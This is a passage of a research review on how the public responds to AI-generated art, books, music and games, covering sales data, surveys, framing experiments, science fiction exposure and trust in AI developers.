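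The analyst, Ross Burton of Game Oracle, calculated that a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of using AI by 2.7 and also cut reviews by 22% to explain this away. A small budget might do both, because a developer who can't afford an illustrator probably can't afford much marketing either.

Games can sell well even with an AI disclosure. Steam games that carried one grossed an estimated $660 million in 2025, and GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year* lists *Call of Duty: Black Ops* and *Stellaris* among the high earners. Fans of a famous series may not read the disclosure on the store page, or may not care about it.

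Reviews show what players thought after they got the game. In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) compared games that disclosed generative AI with games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from rules that designers write. Players recommended the AI games less often. In the 600 reviews that the team read closely, players took AI as a sign that the developer had invested little in the game, which fits the effort explanation. But the two groups also differ in genre and price, and such comparisons can mislead. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found ratings 11.9 points lower for AI-disclosing games than for a comparison group, but set the result aside because every game in the comparison group had at least 80% positive reviews.

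### Buying books without a label

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to Amazon sales. None of the books said whether they contained AI text. Those with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written made up 20% of the books but 12.1% of sales around their launch. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of the books and 71.7% of sales. An average book with substantial AI text therefore sold about half as many copies as an average book with none:

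(12.1 / 20.0) / (71.7 / 62.9) = 0.53.

The books had no AI label, so a label can't be what held back their sales. Readers may have recognized AI prose in the free preview, or the books may have been worse or had less promotion. Their share of sales still rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and the bestselling one sold 80,431 copies.

### Listening on Deezer

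Deezer, a French streaming service, detects and labels AI music. In June 2026, it received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads at the peak (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that such tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of streams in April, and that 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, mostly played by bots rather than listeners. At that rate of fraud, real listening to AI tracks would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

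Deezer's upload and streaming figures don't show that listeners have rejected AI music, even though many say they don't want it. If AI made every song uploaded tomorrow, most of tomorrow's streams would still go to songs that people already know. New songs by unknown human musicians presumably get few plays too, but Deezer's figures don't include a comparison between them and AI songs.

Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the company had removed them from both automated and hand-picked playlists to see how many people would seek them out. This is a reasonable way to measure demand for AI music specifically, but it also hides any AI song that listeners would have enjoyed if Deezer had recommended it. Deezer credits its measures with keeping listening to AI tracks low.

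Many of the tracks may never have been meant for human listeners. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay musicians according to their share of total streams, as Michigan Public explains, so someone can upload thousands of songs and have bots play them to collect royalties. Such uploads increase the AI share of the catalogue but add nothing that listeners would plausibly choose.

Some AI-generated bands get millions of streams on Spotify without telling listeners how the music was made, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Those streams don't show that listeners accept AI music, since many won't have known they were hearing it. A streaming service could test whether listeners avoid AI music by recommending the same AI-generated songs to everyone, showing an AI label to a random half, and comparing how often each half skips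 them.

### Bidding at Christie's

Despite the artists' protest, 28 of the 34 lots in Christie's 2025 sale of AI art sold (Brady, *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000*, 2025). The sale brought in $728,784, above the low estimate of $600,000, but the total included fees (Ocula, *Christie's AI Sale Reels in Younger Crowd*) and the estimate did not (The Day After AI, *Christie's AI Art Auction Hits US$728K, Sparks Debate Over Copyright and Creativity*, 2025). If fees added about a quarter to the winning bids, the bids alone came to roughly $583,000, slightly below the low estimate.

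An auction needs only two keen bidders per lot, so widespread dislike of a work among people who would never have bid doesn't lower its price. The sale shows demand from at most 28 buyers, and some of the works were by established artists such as Refik Anadol and Harold Cohen.

### When attitudes predict choices

Distrust of AI can change people's choices only if they know or suspect beforehand that AI was involved. With most novels on Amazon they don't, so a poll about AI books is little help in predicting which ones will sell. When people do know, the evidence from ads and Kickstarter suggests that their stated attitudes predict the direction of the effect on their choices, though not necessarily its size. These attitudes also seem to matter more when people must judge a maker's competence in advance, as Kickstarter's backers do, than when they can already see how good the work is.

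Abel and Johnson's readers knew about the AI and still offered about as much, but they had already read most of the story and had no other way to find out how it ended. Someone who scrolls past a labelled ad gives up almost nothing, and a shopper on Steam can buy another game. Stated attitudes may therefore predict choices best when a similar human-made work is available at a similar price. To test this, researchers could offer readers the AI-labelled story before they have read any of it, give half of them a human-written alternative, and vary how much more the alternative costs.

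## Do science fiction and media messages make people distrust creative AI?

The evidence that science fiction makes people distrust creative AI tools is weak. In a large American survey about image generators, regular viewers of the genre supported AI art more than other people did, although they also worried more about artists. The Columbia team did find label effects years before most people could have used an image generator, so participants must have already had some idea of such machines, perhaps from films.

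### How stories could shape attitudes

Cultivation theory, which grew out of George Gerbner's research on television, holds that people who repeatedly see the same portrayals come to expect the world to resemble those portrayals. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres. People who watch a lot of science fiction may have seen far more thinking machines on screen than anywhere else, so the genre could shape much of what they expect from real ones.

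A related theory is that viewers absorbed in a story, a state psychologists call transportation, picture the scene, feel for the characters and are less inclined to argue with what the story implies. But science fiction's fantastic settings may weaken this effect. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes research by Rapp and colleagues in which people used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from everyday stories.

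Under both theories, whether science fiction causes distrust depends on the machines it portrays. HAL 9000 murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, but Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films are helpful. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 Americans which images from a list came to mind when they thought of AI. Of those surveyed, 647 chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots.

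News stories also frame AI in different ways, meaning they present it so that one interpretation stands out. Researchers distinguish a "social progress" frame, in which a technology improves life, from a "Pandora's box" frame, in which it gets out of control. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found the progress frame in 55% of news coverage of AI between March and October 2020, and the Pandora's box frame in 33%.

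The menacing machines of famous science fiction also do different things from Midjourney. Skynet in *The Terminator* could leave viewers uneasy about AI in general, but it does none of the specific things artists complain about in image generators, such as copying drawing styles or undercutting illustrators.

### Support and worry in December 2022

Some of the same researchers surveyed 1,035 American adults about image generators in December 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. The respondents came from opt-in panels, and their answers are now mainly useful as a historical baseline:

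| Statement | Support or agree | Oppose or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Development of AI art generators | 36% | 20% |
| AI images can be real art | 45% | 24% |
| AI images should be allowed to compete against human art | 23% | 50% |
| AI image generators will take jobs from human artists | 51% | 21% |
| AI image generators will steal human artists' styles | 47% | 21% |

The team averaged the first three answers into a score for support and the last two into a score for negative beliefs, each from 0 to 4. The two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so a person's support for AI art was almost no guide to whether they expected it to hurt artists. If the answers about development and jobs were also unrelated, about 18% of respondents (0.36 × 0.51) both supported the generators and expected them to take artists' jobs. A poll that asked only one of these questions would count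 these people as simply for or against AI art.

More recent polls, such as Pew's on paintings and songs, asked different questions, so comparing them with these figures can't show whether opinion has become more negative since 2022.

The team also asked how often people watched science fiction, coding the answers from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). They adjusted for age, politics, religion, overall television viewing and several other traits. Each step up in science fiction viewing then went with 0.13 points more support for AI art and 0.07 points more negative beliefs. Between the least and most frequent viewers, the differences were therefore

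3 × 0.13 = 0.39 for support, and 3 × 0.07 = 0.21 for negative beliefs.

People who followed technology news showed the same two differences, but larger, at 0.69 and 0.42. The team also measured how far each person's answers were from the neutral midpoint, in either direction, and frequent science fiction viewers gave stronger answers on both subjects. One would not expect this if science fiction, which went with stronger views on both sides, simply frightened people.

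This survey didn't assign people to watch science fiction, so it doesn't demonstrate that science fiction "increases support" for AI-generated art, although the 2025 review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* says it does. Someone who is interested in technology might watch more science fiction, like the new tools, and also have heard more of the complaints against them. It is also possible that some respondents agree with most statements and say they do most things often. A few dozen such respondents would raise both scores among "frequent viewers".

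The earlier survey by Brewer and colleagues gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. It used a probability sample and asked nearly the same question about science fiction viewing, but it measured support for AI in general. The team interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Science fiction viewing predicted neither how much people supported AI in March nor how their support changed over the next six months. The survey's focus on AI in general could also explain why its result differed.

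When asked what first came to mind about AI, 11% of these respondents mentioned science fiction, often a menacing machine such as Skynet. Those who did were no less supportive of AI than otherwise similar people who didn't.

Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. The team's final model gives the difference in later support for each step of viewing, among people with the same initial support, as

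0.02 + (0.06 × news) − (0.09 × talk),

where "news" is how often someone follows technology news and "talk" is how often they discuss technology, both from 0 to 3. For someone who follows the news nearly every day but seldom discusses technology, each step of viewing goes with 0.20 points more support. For someone with the opposite habits, it goes with 0.25 points less. The researchers had expected mostly favourable news to encourage a favourable reading of fiction, and had suggested that conversations might dwell on its threatening machines. But all three combinations of habits that they added to the model explained less than 1% of the variation in later support, so this is a refinement of a small effect at best.

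### Four tweets about AI art

The 2022 survey also contained an experiment. Before answering the questions about image generators, respondents saw one of four real tweets or no tweet, chosen at random. About 200 people were in each group.

| Source of the tweet | Message | Difference in support, compared with no tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Suhail Doshi, founder of Playground AI | Making AI art "is real art" | +0.23 |
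| RJ Palmer, digital artist | A new generator's images look human-made, and the artist is "extremely concerned" | −0.28 |
| CNN | Artists are furious that their work trained AI | −0.16, which could be chance |
| *The New York Times* | Jason Allen's prize, the backlash and Allen's defence | No significant difference |

Individual support scores had a spread of about one point, so Doshi's and Palmer's tweets had standardised effect sizes between 0.2 and 0.3. That is close to the label effect in the 16 writing experiments, although people here were judging AI art in general rather than rating a work. Because participants were randomly assigned, the clear differences show that even a short message from an artist can reduce support for creative AI tools, at least for a few minutes.

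It is harder to tell which part of each tweet mattered. Doshi's included two AI-generated images and mentioned spending an hour and a half adjusting details such as hair and lipstick. Readers may have warmed to AI art because of the claim that it is real art, the pictures themselves, or the evidence of effort. Palmer's tweet partly complimented the software by saying that the images looked "100% human made". The CNN tweet was the only one that mentioned training data. Its effect was weaker than that of Palmer's tweet, but the gap between −0.16 and −0.28 is too small to separate from chance, so it isn't good evidence that consent matters less than a working artist's worry.

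None of the tweets clearly changed what people believed about jobs and stolen styles. Palmer's came closest, raising negative beliefs by 0.18 points, which again could be chance. About half the sample already held such beliefs, and a short tweet expressing concern gave them little new information. The tweet may have worked by reminding people of the harm to artists as they decided whether to support the tools. Framing researchers often find that a message can change how much weight people give a consideration without changing what they think is true.

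The result for the two-sided tweet fits earlier framing research, in which opposing messages cancelled each other out. People who read about AI art outside an experiment usually see both sides eventually, so one-sided messages could have much smaller effects on them. The team also measured opinions only once, right after the tweet, so the effects might not have lasted until the next day.

Palmer's tweet worked more strongly on people who watched more science fiction. Each step up the viewing scale made its effect 0.26 points more negative. The average respondent scored 1.08 for viewing. If the overall effect of −0.28 applies to that person, the estimate for someone who watches nearly every day is

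−0.28 − 0.26 × (3 − 1.08) = −0.78.

The same calculation gives almost exactly zero for someone who seldom watches science fiction. Perhaps years of stories about dangerous machines leave viewers fairly enthusiastic about AI but quick to react to a warning. The result needs to be replicated, though, because the team tested whether three traits (science fiction viewing, news use and political ideology) changed the effects of four tweets. With 12 tests, the chance of at least one false finding is about 11%, even at a strict 1% threshold.

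### Experiments with robots and weapons

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe a similar pattern in Good Authority, from an experiment in which they asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" in some versions of the questions did not change opposition. The researchers also asked half the sample which science fiction films and programmes they had seen, and then asked about the weapons. The other half answered the weapons questions first. Reminding people of the films first did not change opposition overall, but it increased opposition among those who had seen the most.

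Campaigners who compare a technology to the Terminator may mostly reach people who know the films well. Most of the respondents who explained in their own words why they opposed autonomous weapons gave moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction. This is some evidence against the idea that people oppose a technology because a film has scared them, though people have plenty of other reasons to fear autonomous weapons.

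Appel and colleagues tested the effect of watching a whole film. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends a care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists and a man who says he is building a time machine. Afterwards, students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what care robots could do, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use one, with a margin of error of about half a point. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.97 and 0.12 points.

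The film therefore taught people what such a robot might be for, and they still had that idea a fortnight later. Whether it made them want one is unclear. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, in which clearer ideas made students feel that care robots fitted their own principles, and this feeling made them more willing to use one. Multiplying the three steps gives

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30 points.

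However, only the first step rests on random assignment. Students who already approved of care robots may have given favourable answers to all the later questions. The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea of the technology could put some people off, which would explain why the overall effect was smaller than the indirect one. The robot in this film is a friend, and a film about a murderous robot might have been just as informative but had the opposite effect on willingness.

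Brewer and colleagues describe an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues in which people saw a written message about AI and a picture. Support for AI was highest when a message about progress came with a picture of a friendly robot, and lowest when a Pandora's box message came with a menacing image such as Skynet. Fictional images can therefore help shift opinion when a message gives people a reason to take them seriously. None of these studies tested the equivalent for creative tools, such as an article about lost illustration work with a picture of the Terminator at the top.

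### People who watch more robot films

Surveys of viewers mostly find that science fiction fans are friendlier to technology. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and how they felt about robots. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes (a correlation of −0.28), whether the films' robots were friendly or threatening. Only three individual films, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were linked to more positive attitudes, and all three have sympathetic robots. No film with menacing robots was linked to more negative attitudes.

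A correlation of that size means the number of films accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. The sample was also unusual, since 132 of the respondents were at a London screening of *Blade Runner* where people came in costume and could meet a real robot. Riek and colleagues point out that people who like science fiction may already have been interested in technology.

A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 found a similar link for copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable, two technologies that hardly exist outside fiction. On five-point scales, the most frequent viewers of science fiction supported mind copying by 0.93 points more than the least frequent viewers, and planetary engineering by 0.48 points more. Fiction about mind copying is often grim, as in the television series *Black Mirror*, which has shown copied minds imprisoned as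 servants. But even a frightening story makes an invention easy to picture, and may leave some viewers excited about it.

That survey also measured immersion, meaning how absorbed people felt in science fiction. Immersion statistically accounted for almost all of the link with viewing for planetary engineering, but almost none of it for mind copying. The researchers gave everyone who seldom watched the genre an immersion score of zero, so the score partly measures viewing itself. This makes the planetary engineering result weaker support for the immersion theory than it appears.

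Autonomous weapons are the exception: people who had seen more science fiction were more opposed to them. Frequent viewers don't seem to be for or against new machines in general. They may find it easier to picture what a technology would do, and like or dislike it accordingly.

### Borrowing plots from films people haven't seen

Science fiction plots reach people who never watch the genre, so counting how often people watch it could miss much of its influence. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures*, half before ChatGPT's release and half in 2024 and 2025. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being asked. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Seven of the eight students who thought the genre hadn't affected them had also mentioned it.

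Vicsek and Pinter asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what they expected to happen. The students imagined bad futures easily, often giving little more than a film title ("Like the Matrix!"). Their good futures were mostly vague, or were modest extensions of the present, such as robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". But most of the students didn't expect the films' disasters to happen. They thought the stories exaggerated a real problem, or might come true in a century or two, and a few had become more positive about AI because they found the films excessively negative.

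This is a reason for caution about polls in which people mention the Terminator, since it may be the easiest example for them to think of and not the source of their opinion.

In the first round of interviews, students often assumed that no machine would match human creativity in the foreseeable future. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or Midjourney, and that assumption had largely disappeared. Some worried that AI was already moving into the arts. Students in the second round also relied less on films when they talked about AI. The two rounds involved different students, so the interviews can't show that using the tools changed anyone's mind. If using them did, science fiction may now have less influence on opinions of image generators than it had in 2022, when far fewer people had tried one.

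The studies of science fiction and the tweet experiment differ in what they asked about and in whether they can show cause and effect:

| Study | Subject | Did researchers randomly assign the media exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey, tweets | AI art | Yes |
| 2022 survey, science fiction viewing | AI art | No |
| Appel and colleagues | Care robots | Yes |
| Young and Carpenter | Autonomous weapons | Wording and reminder of films only |
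| Brewer and colleagues | AI in general | No, but they interviewed people twice |
| Riek and colleagues | Robots | No |
| 2024 survey | Mind copying and planetary engineering | No |
| Vicsek and Pinter | Futures with AI and robots | No |

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to watch a film and then asked what they thought of an image generator. Only those who used tweets combined random assignment with a question about creative tools, and the tweets weren't science fiction.

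### Do doomsday stories distract from artists' jobs?

Stories about rebellious machines could also affect distrust of creative tools by drawing attention away from ordinary harms. There is a hint of this in the survey by Nader and colleagues. Among people who thought entertainment media portrayed AI realistically, 54% said AI could replace human jobs, compared with 69% of those who thought the portrayals unrealistic. The first group was also more optimistic about AI's future. They were slightly more likely to say that AI could take over the world (24% against 19%), but with groups this small, that gap could easily be chance. Again, these are only correlations, and people who know more about AI might be both more sceptical of films and more alert to job losses.

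In three preregistered experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The headlines were about AI in general, but if the result also holds for creative AI, frightening stories about superintelligence shouldn't make people less concerned about harm to illustrators.

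Warnings of catastrophe are probably not the most effective way to turn people against an image generator. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. Palmer's tweet, which described an artist looking at four machine-made pictures, was closer to the messages about jobs and children.

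## How much of the distrust is aimed at the companies that make the tools?

Many people distrust AI developers, but surveys that measure trust in both AI and its developers don't show that people trust the developers less. Researchers have hardly studied whether distrust of a developer makes people think worse of its image or music generator.

### Do people trust AI's makers less than AI?

The broadcaster CNBC and the survey company Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine AI industry leaders "to act responsibly on AI". Euronews published *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers? Even less trusted* in August 2026, a week after the poll came out.

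According to TechSpot, at least 65% of respondents distrusted each leader on the list. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman (31%), Elon Musk (30%) and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg (29%). Gizmodo reports that about 75% distrusted Altman, which is impossible if 31% trusted him, so at least one of these reports is wrong.

The trust and distrust figures for Nadella add up to 100%, which suggests that the poll had no option for people who were unsure. Many 19-year-olds have presumably never heard of him. People can also dislike a famous executive for reasons largely unrelated to the company's products.

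Trust in AI itself is about as low. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), 37% of Americans trusted AI a lot or some in May, slightly more than the share of young people who trusted Nadella. Another 36% did not trust AI at all, up from 27% the previous August. The questions and age groups differ too much for a precise comparison, but these figures don't support the headline.

Pew's June 2026 survey doesn't support it either. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52%. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, takes this to mean that people trust AI less the more they see of it. But Pew asked about concern, and someone can be concerned about AI because they expect it to work very well.

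Two American surveys let people say that they had no view. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll, conducted in March, of a probability sample of 1,397 adults. It asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development "represent your interests". 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. This is a demanding test of trust, because someone can think a company is honest without feeling that it represents them.

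For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025. They asked about generative AI systems rather than developers, but one statement came close to addressing developers' motives. Of the respondents, 29% agreed that the systems "are designed to operate with the public's best interest", 42% disagreed and the rest did neither. 49% agreed that the systems can produce reliable content, so at least a fifth of respondents thought the systems capable of reliable work without agreeing that they were designed for the public's benefit.

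### Different groups distrust the leaders and the output

Quinnipiac also asked how often people could trust the information that AI generates. The groups most suspicious of that information were often not the ones most critical of the people in charge:

| Group | Can hardly ever trust AI's information | Leaders of AI development don't represent them |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 29% | 35% |
| Democrats | 28% | 54% |
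| Born 1997–2008 | 25% | 52% |
| Born 1928–1945 | 39% | 19% |
| Say they know a great deal about AI | 25% | 64% |
| Say they know hardly anything about AI | 44% | 29% |

Much of the variation in the last column comes from how many people felt able to answer. Among the oldest respondents, for example, 76% said they didn't know enough. Among those with a view, between about 87% and 97% of each group in the table said the leaders did not represent them. People who know more about AI are therefore more likely to have an opinion about who runs it, but they are no more negative than others who have one.

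Party differences in trust are harder to reconcile with the idea that people judge AI's output by its makers. Republicans are significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies, according to Axios (2026), which ranks the reputations of 100 well-known companies with the pollster Harris. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, supporters of the two parties were almost equally likely to say they could hardly ever trust AI's information. That question was about accuracy, though, and distrust of a company might affect opinions of AI-made pictures differently.

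### Twelve countries

The best comparison between trust in AI and trust in its developers is *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Tampere University in Finland. In autumn 2024, 11,259 adults rated from one to seven how much they trusted AI in general, tech companies developing AI, and "the social media giants". All of them used at least one smart or AI technology every day, which could be ChatGPT or Midjourney but also a smart watch or a robot vacuum cleaner.

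Participants trusted developers about as much as they trusted AI. The American averages were 3.44 for developers and 3.42 for AI. Developers scored slightly higher than AI in five countries and slightly lower in seven, always by less than 0.2 points. Social media giants scored 0.3 to 0.6 points lower than developers in every country, even though the survey gave Google as an example of both. People also seem to distinguish AI companies from the wider technology sector. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* reports that the two rank differently in Britain and the United States.

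These results don't cover people who avoid such technology, and they are two years old. Developers' reputations could have fallen faster than AI's since then.

Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* says that the study highlights a "close relationship" between the two kinds of trust. Similar averages don't establish this. If half the participants gave AI a five and developers a two, and the other half did the reverse, the averages would be identical although nobody trusted both. A better sign of a relationship is that the same traits predicted both. These are the results for the 1,269 Americans in the team's statistical models:

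| Trait | Trust in AI | Trust in developers | Trust in social media giants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels that technology connects them with others | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Has a positive view of AI | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Feels able to learn to use AI | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Variation in trust that the full model explains | 50% | 34% | 33% |

The first three rows use standardised units. Someone whose view of AI is one standard deviation more positive trusts AI 0.39 standard deviations more, but AI developers only 0.28 more. These estimates control for age, gender, economic status, use of AI at work, and feelings of autonomy and competence with technology.

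In every country except Japan, a positive view of AI predicted trust in AI better than it predicted trust in developers. In Ireland, it didn't reliably predict trust in developers. Some people who like AI are evidently wary of the companies behind it.

The sense of connection predicted all three kinds of trust in all twelve countries. Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that people feel safer with a technology when using it gives them a sense of belonging. As in the 2022 survey about image generators, some people may also choose high numbers on most scales.

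### What people complain about on Reddit

Reddit posts show which reasons people give without a pollster's prompting. Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Crowdworkers labelled about 2,700 of the posts, and the team checked AI models against those labels before choosing models to label the rest. Trust appeared in 31% of posts and distrust in 26%, while 41% expressed neither and 1% both.

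A model then assigned each post one main reason from a list of six. Most distrustful posts were about the writer's own experience of using AI. Views of the companies responsible for the AI came up more often in distrustful posts than in trusting ones, but far less often than personal experience.

A post could express several kinds of distrust. Of the posts with any distrust, about 88% described AI as unreliable and 66% as incompetent. Fewer called it opaque (38%), dishonest (28%) or malevolent (16%). The figures for the less common categories are the least certain because annotators disagreed about them. Among the distrustful posts that people labelled, most annotators saw opaqueness in only 11%, but at least one saw it in 67%.

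The results probably understate how often users blame developers. Someone who writes that ChatGPT has got worse since OpenAI started cutting costs is describing a personal experience and blaming a company, but the team recorded only one main reason per post. The team also defined opaqueness as a lack of openness about how AI uses data, which is usually the developer's decision. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* also cautions that people may express ethical worries less openly on social media than complaints about performance.

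Distrust rose around OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023. OpenAI's board also dismissed Altman that month and took him back within days, so monthly figures can't show whether users were reacting to the products or to the turmoil at the company.

Reddit users are younger and more interested in technology than most people, and the team studied only posts in English. It also chose forums about AI, where people who refuse to use AI have little reason to post. This sample may help explain why trust was more common than distrust on Reddit, while 63% of Americans in Morning Consult's poll trusted AI only a little or not at all. The team counted posts rather than people, so one person who complains every day counts many times.

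Many of the posts were about chatbots, and reliability means something different for art. A painting of a forest can't be wrong in the way ChatGPT's answer to a physics problem can, so people who object to AI art probably have other reasons, which might involve the companies more often.

### Does distrust pass from a company to its tool?

Only one of these studies, Sugiyama and Burke's *Making Sense of Generative AI for Creating Art*, measured trust in creative tools specifically. It surveyed 112 Americans through Prolific in April 2024. Trust in generative AI for making art was higher among people who used it for art more often (a correlation of 0.24) and among people more inclined to adopt new technology (0.25). With so few participants, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.41.

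The survey had no question about trust in developers. The closest was a scale of how vulnerable people feel to those behind technology, including criminals as well as companies. One item was about high-tech companies convincing people that they need things they don't. Higher scores went with slightly more favourable associations with AI art, which Sugiyama and Burke take to mean that people who feel vulnerable to technology also like it more. But the scale is part of an index of willingness to adopt technology, and feeling vulnerable should lower a person's score on that index. If the team reversed the answers before adding them up, as such an index would normally require, then the people with slightly more favourable associations were those who felt less vulnerable.

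For AI in general, more evidence links people's attitudes to their trust in companies. Cvetkovic and colleagues cite studies in which people who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes towards AI, and people who trusted corporations were more likely to trust AI. Another study linked trust in the company behind a voice assistant to willingness to use the assistant.

A general dislike of AI could produce such links even if nobody's opinion of a company affected their opinion of its tool. Suppose that people's general attitude to AI has a correlation of 0.6 with their trust in a developer and 0.7 with their trust in its image generator. If there is no other connection between the two kinds of trust, they will still have a correlation of

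0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Researchers who found this correlation in a survey could wrongly conclude that improving the company's reputation would make people view the generator more favorably. Adjusting for general attitude would help, but if the survey measured that attitude imprecisely, part of the 0.42 correlation would remain and look like an effect of the company.

Distrust of a tool could also lead to distrust of the company that makes it. People on Reddit mostly explained their distrust by what happened when they used AI, and someone whose generator repeatedly fails to follow instructions may start to doubt its developer. If a developer trains a tool on artists' work without permission, that could damage trust in both the tool and the company.

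Some survey questions about AI tools partly measure opinions of the tools' makers. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* found that people who generally trusted others distrusted AI less. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that participants thought the distrust questions were about people deliberately programming AI to do bad things.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs in a measure of trust in AI. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) developed a ten-item scale covering how capable, responsive and transparent AI seems. Interviewees raised copyright and the accountability of institutions, but the team treated these as broader considerations and left them out of the scale. Another scale they list includes "institutional credibility". A study using that scale would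 find a stronger link between trust in AI and trust in companies, partly because both measures would include questions about institutions.

Two studies described in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* offer more direct evidence about cause, but they suggest different answers. Kennedy and colleagues found that people trusted an algorithm more if it came from a prestigious university than if it came from a private company. This suggests that the maker's identity can matter, although the study wasn't about art and a university may seem more competent as well as better intentioned. Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans' trust in various institutions to develop AI responsibly did not predict whether they supported developing it. They ran their survey soon after the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, when some people may have been angry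 with Facebook without changing their minds about AI.

A product can also keep a fairly good reputation while its maker faces controversy. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons say they aren't fans of the AI giants. Yet YouGov found that ChatGPT was better regarded in Britain than the average AI brand in almost every respect, despite controversies over OpenAI's effect on privacy and intellectual property and a court battle between Altman and Musk. YouGov compared ChatGPT only with other AI brands, so the finding doesn't show that ChatGPT is popular or that the controversies did it no harm.

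The Columbia team's AI labels lowered suggested prices without naming a company, so the label effect can't require distrust of a particular developer. Participants might have disliked technology companies in general, but the labels didn't draw attention to any.

Researchers could test whether distrust of a company makes people distrust its tools by showing all participants the same AI-made pictures and randomly choosing which of them read about misconduct by the developer. The misconduct should be unrelated to art, such as hiding a data breach, because a story about training data would give people a separate reason to object to the pictures. If participants who read about the breach trusted the generator less or rated its pictures lower, general dislike of AI couldn't explain the difference.

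## How are publics likely to judge more capable systems?

Better output alone will probably not win people over to more capable AI systems. Readers rated prize-winning stories lower when a label credited them to AI, and Americans have become more negative about AI while using it more. It is much less certain that people's reasons for disliking AI art will apply to a system that recommends medical treatment or decides who gets a loan.

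Findings about AI art apply to another use of AI only if the same causes are present there. A listener who thinks less of an AI song because nobody felt anything while writing it has no such reason to think less of an AI weather forecast. The findings apply to more capable systems only if the causes remain as the systems improve. If people objected to AI pictures only because of misshapen hands, they would stop objecting once generators drew hands well.

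### Does better work change people's minds?

The prize-winning stories show that good writing doesn't remove the penalty, but the penalty could matter less as the work improves. In Porter and Machery's study, readers who weren't told who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's 1.12 points above those of famous poets, while an AI label lowered a poem's rating by 0.81 points compared with a human label. If these effects simply add up, a correctly labelled AI poem would still rate about 0.3 points above a correctly labelled human one. The effects may not add up this way, and those readers seldom read poetry. Still, people could prefer what AI makes even if they continue to dislike AI authorship.

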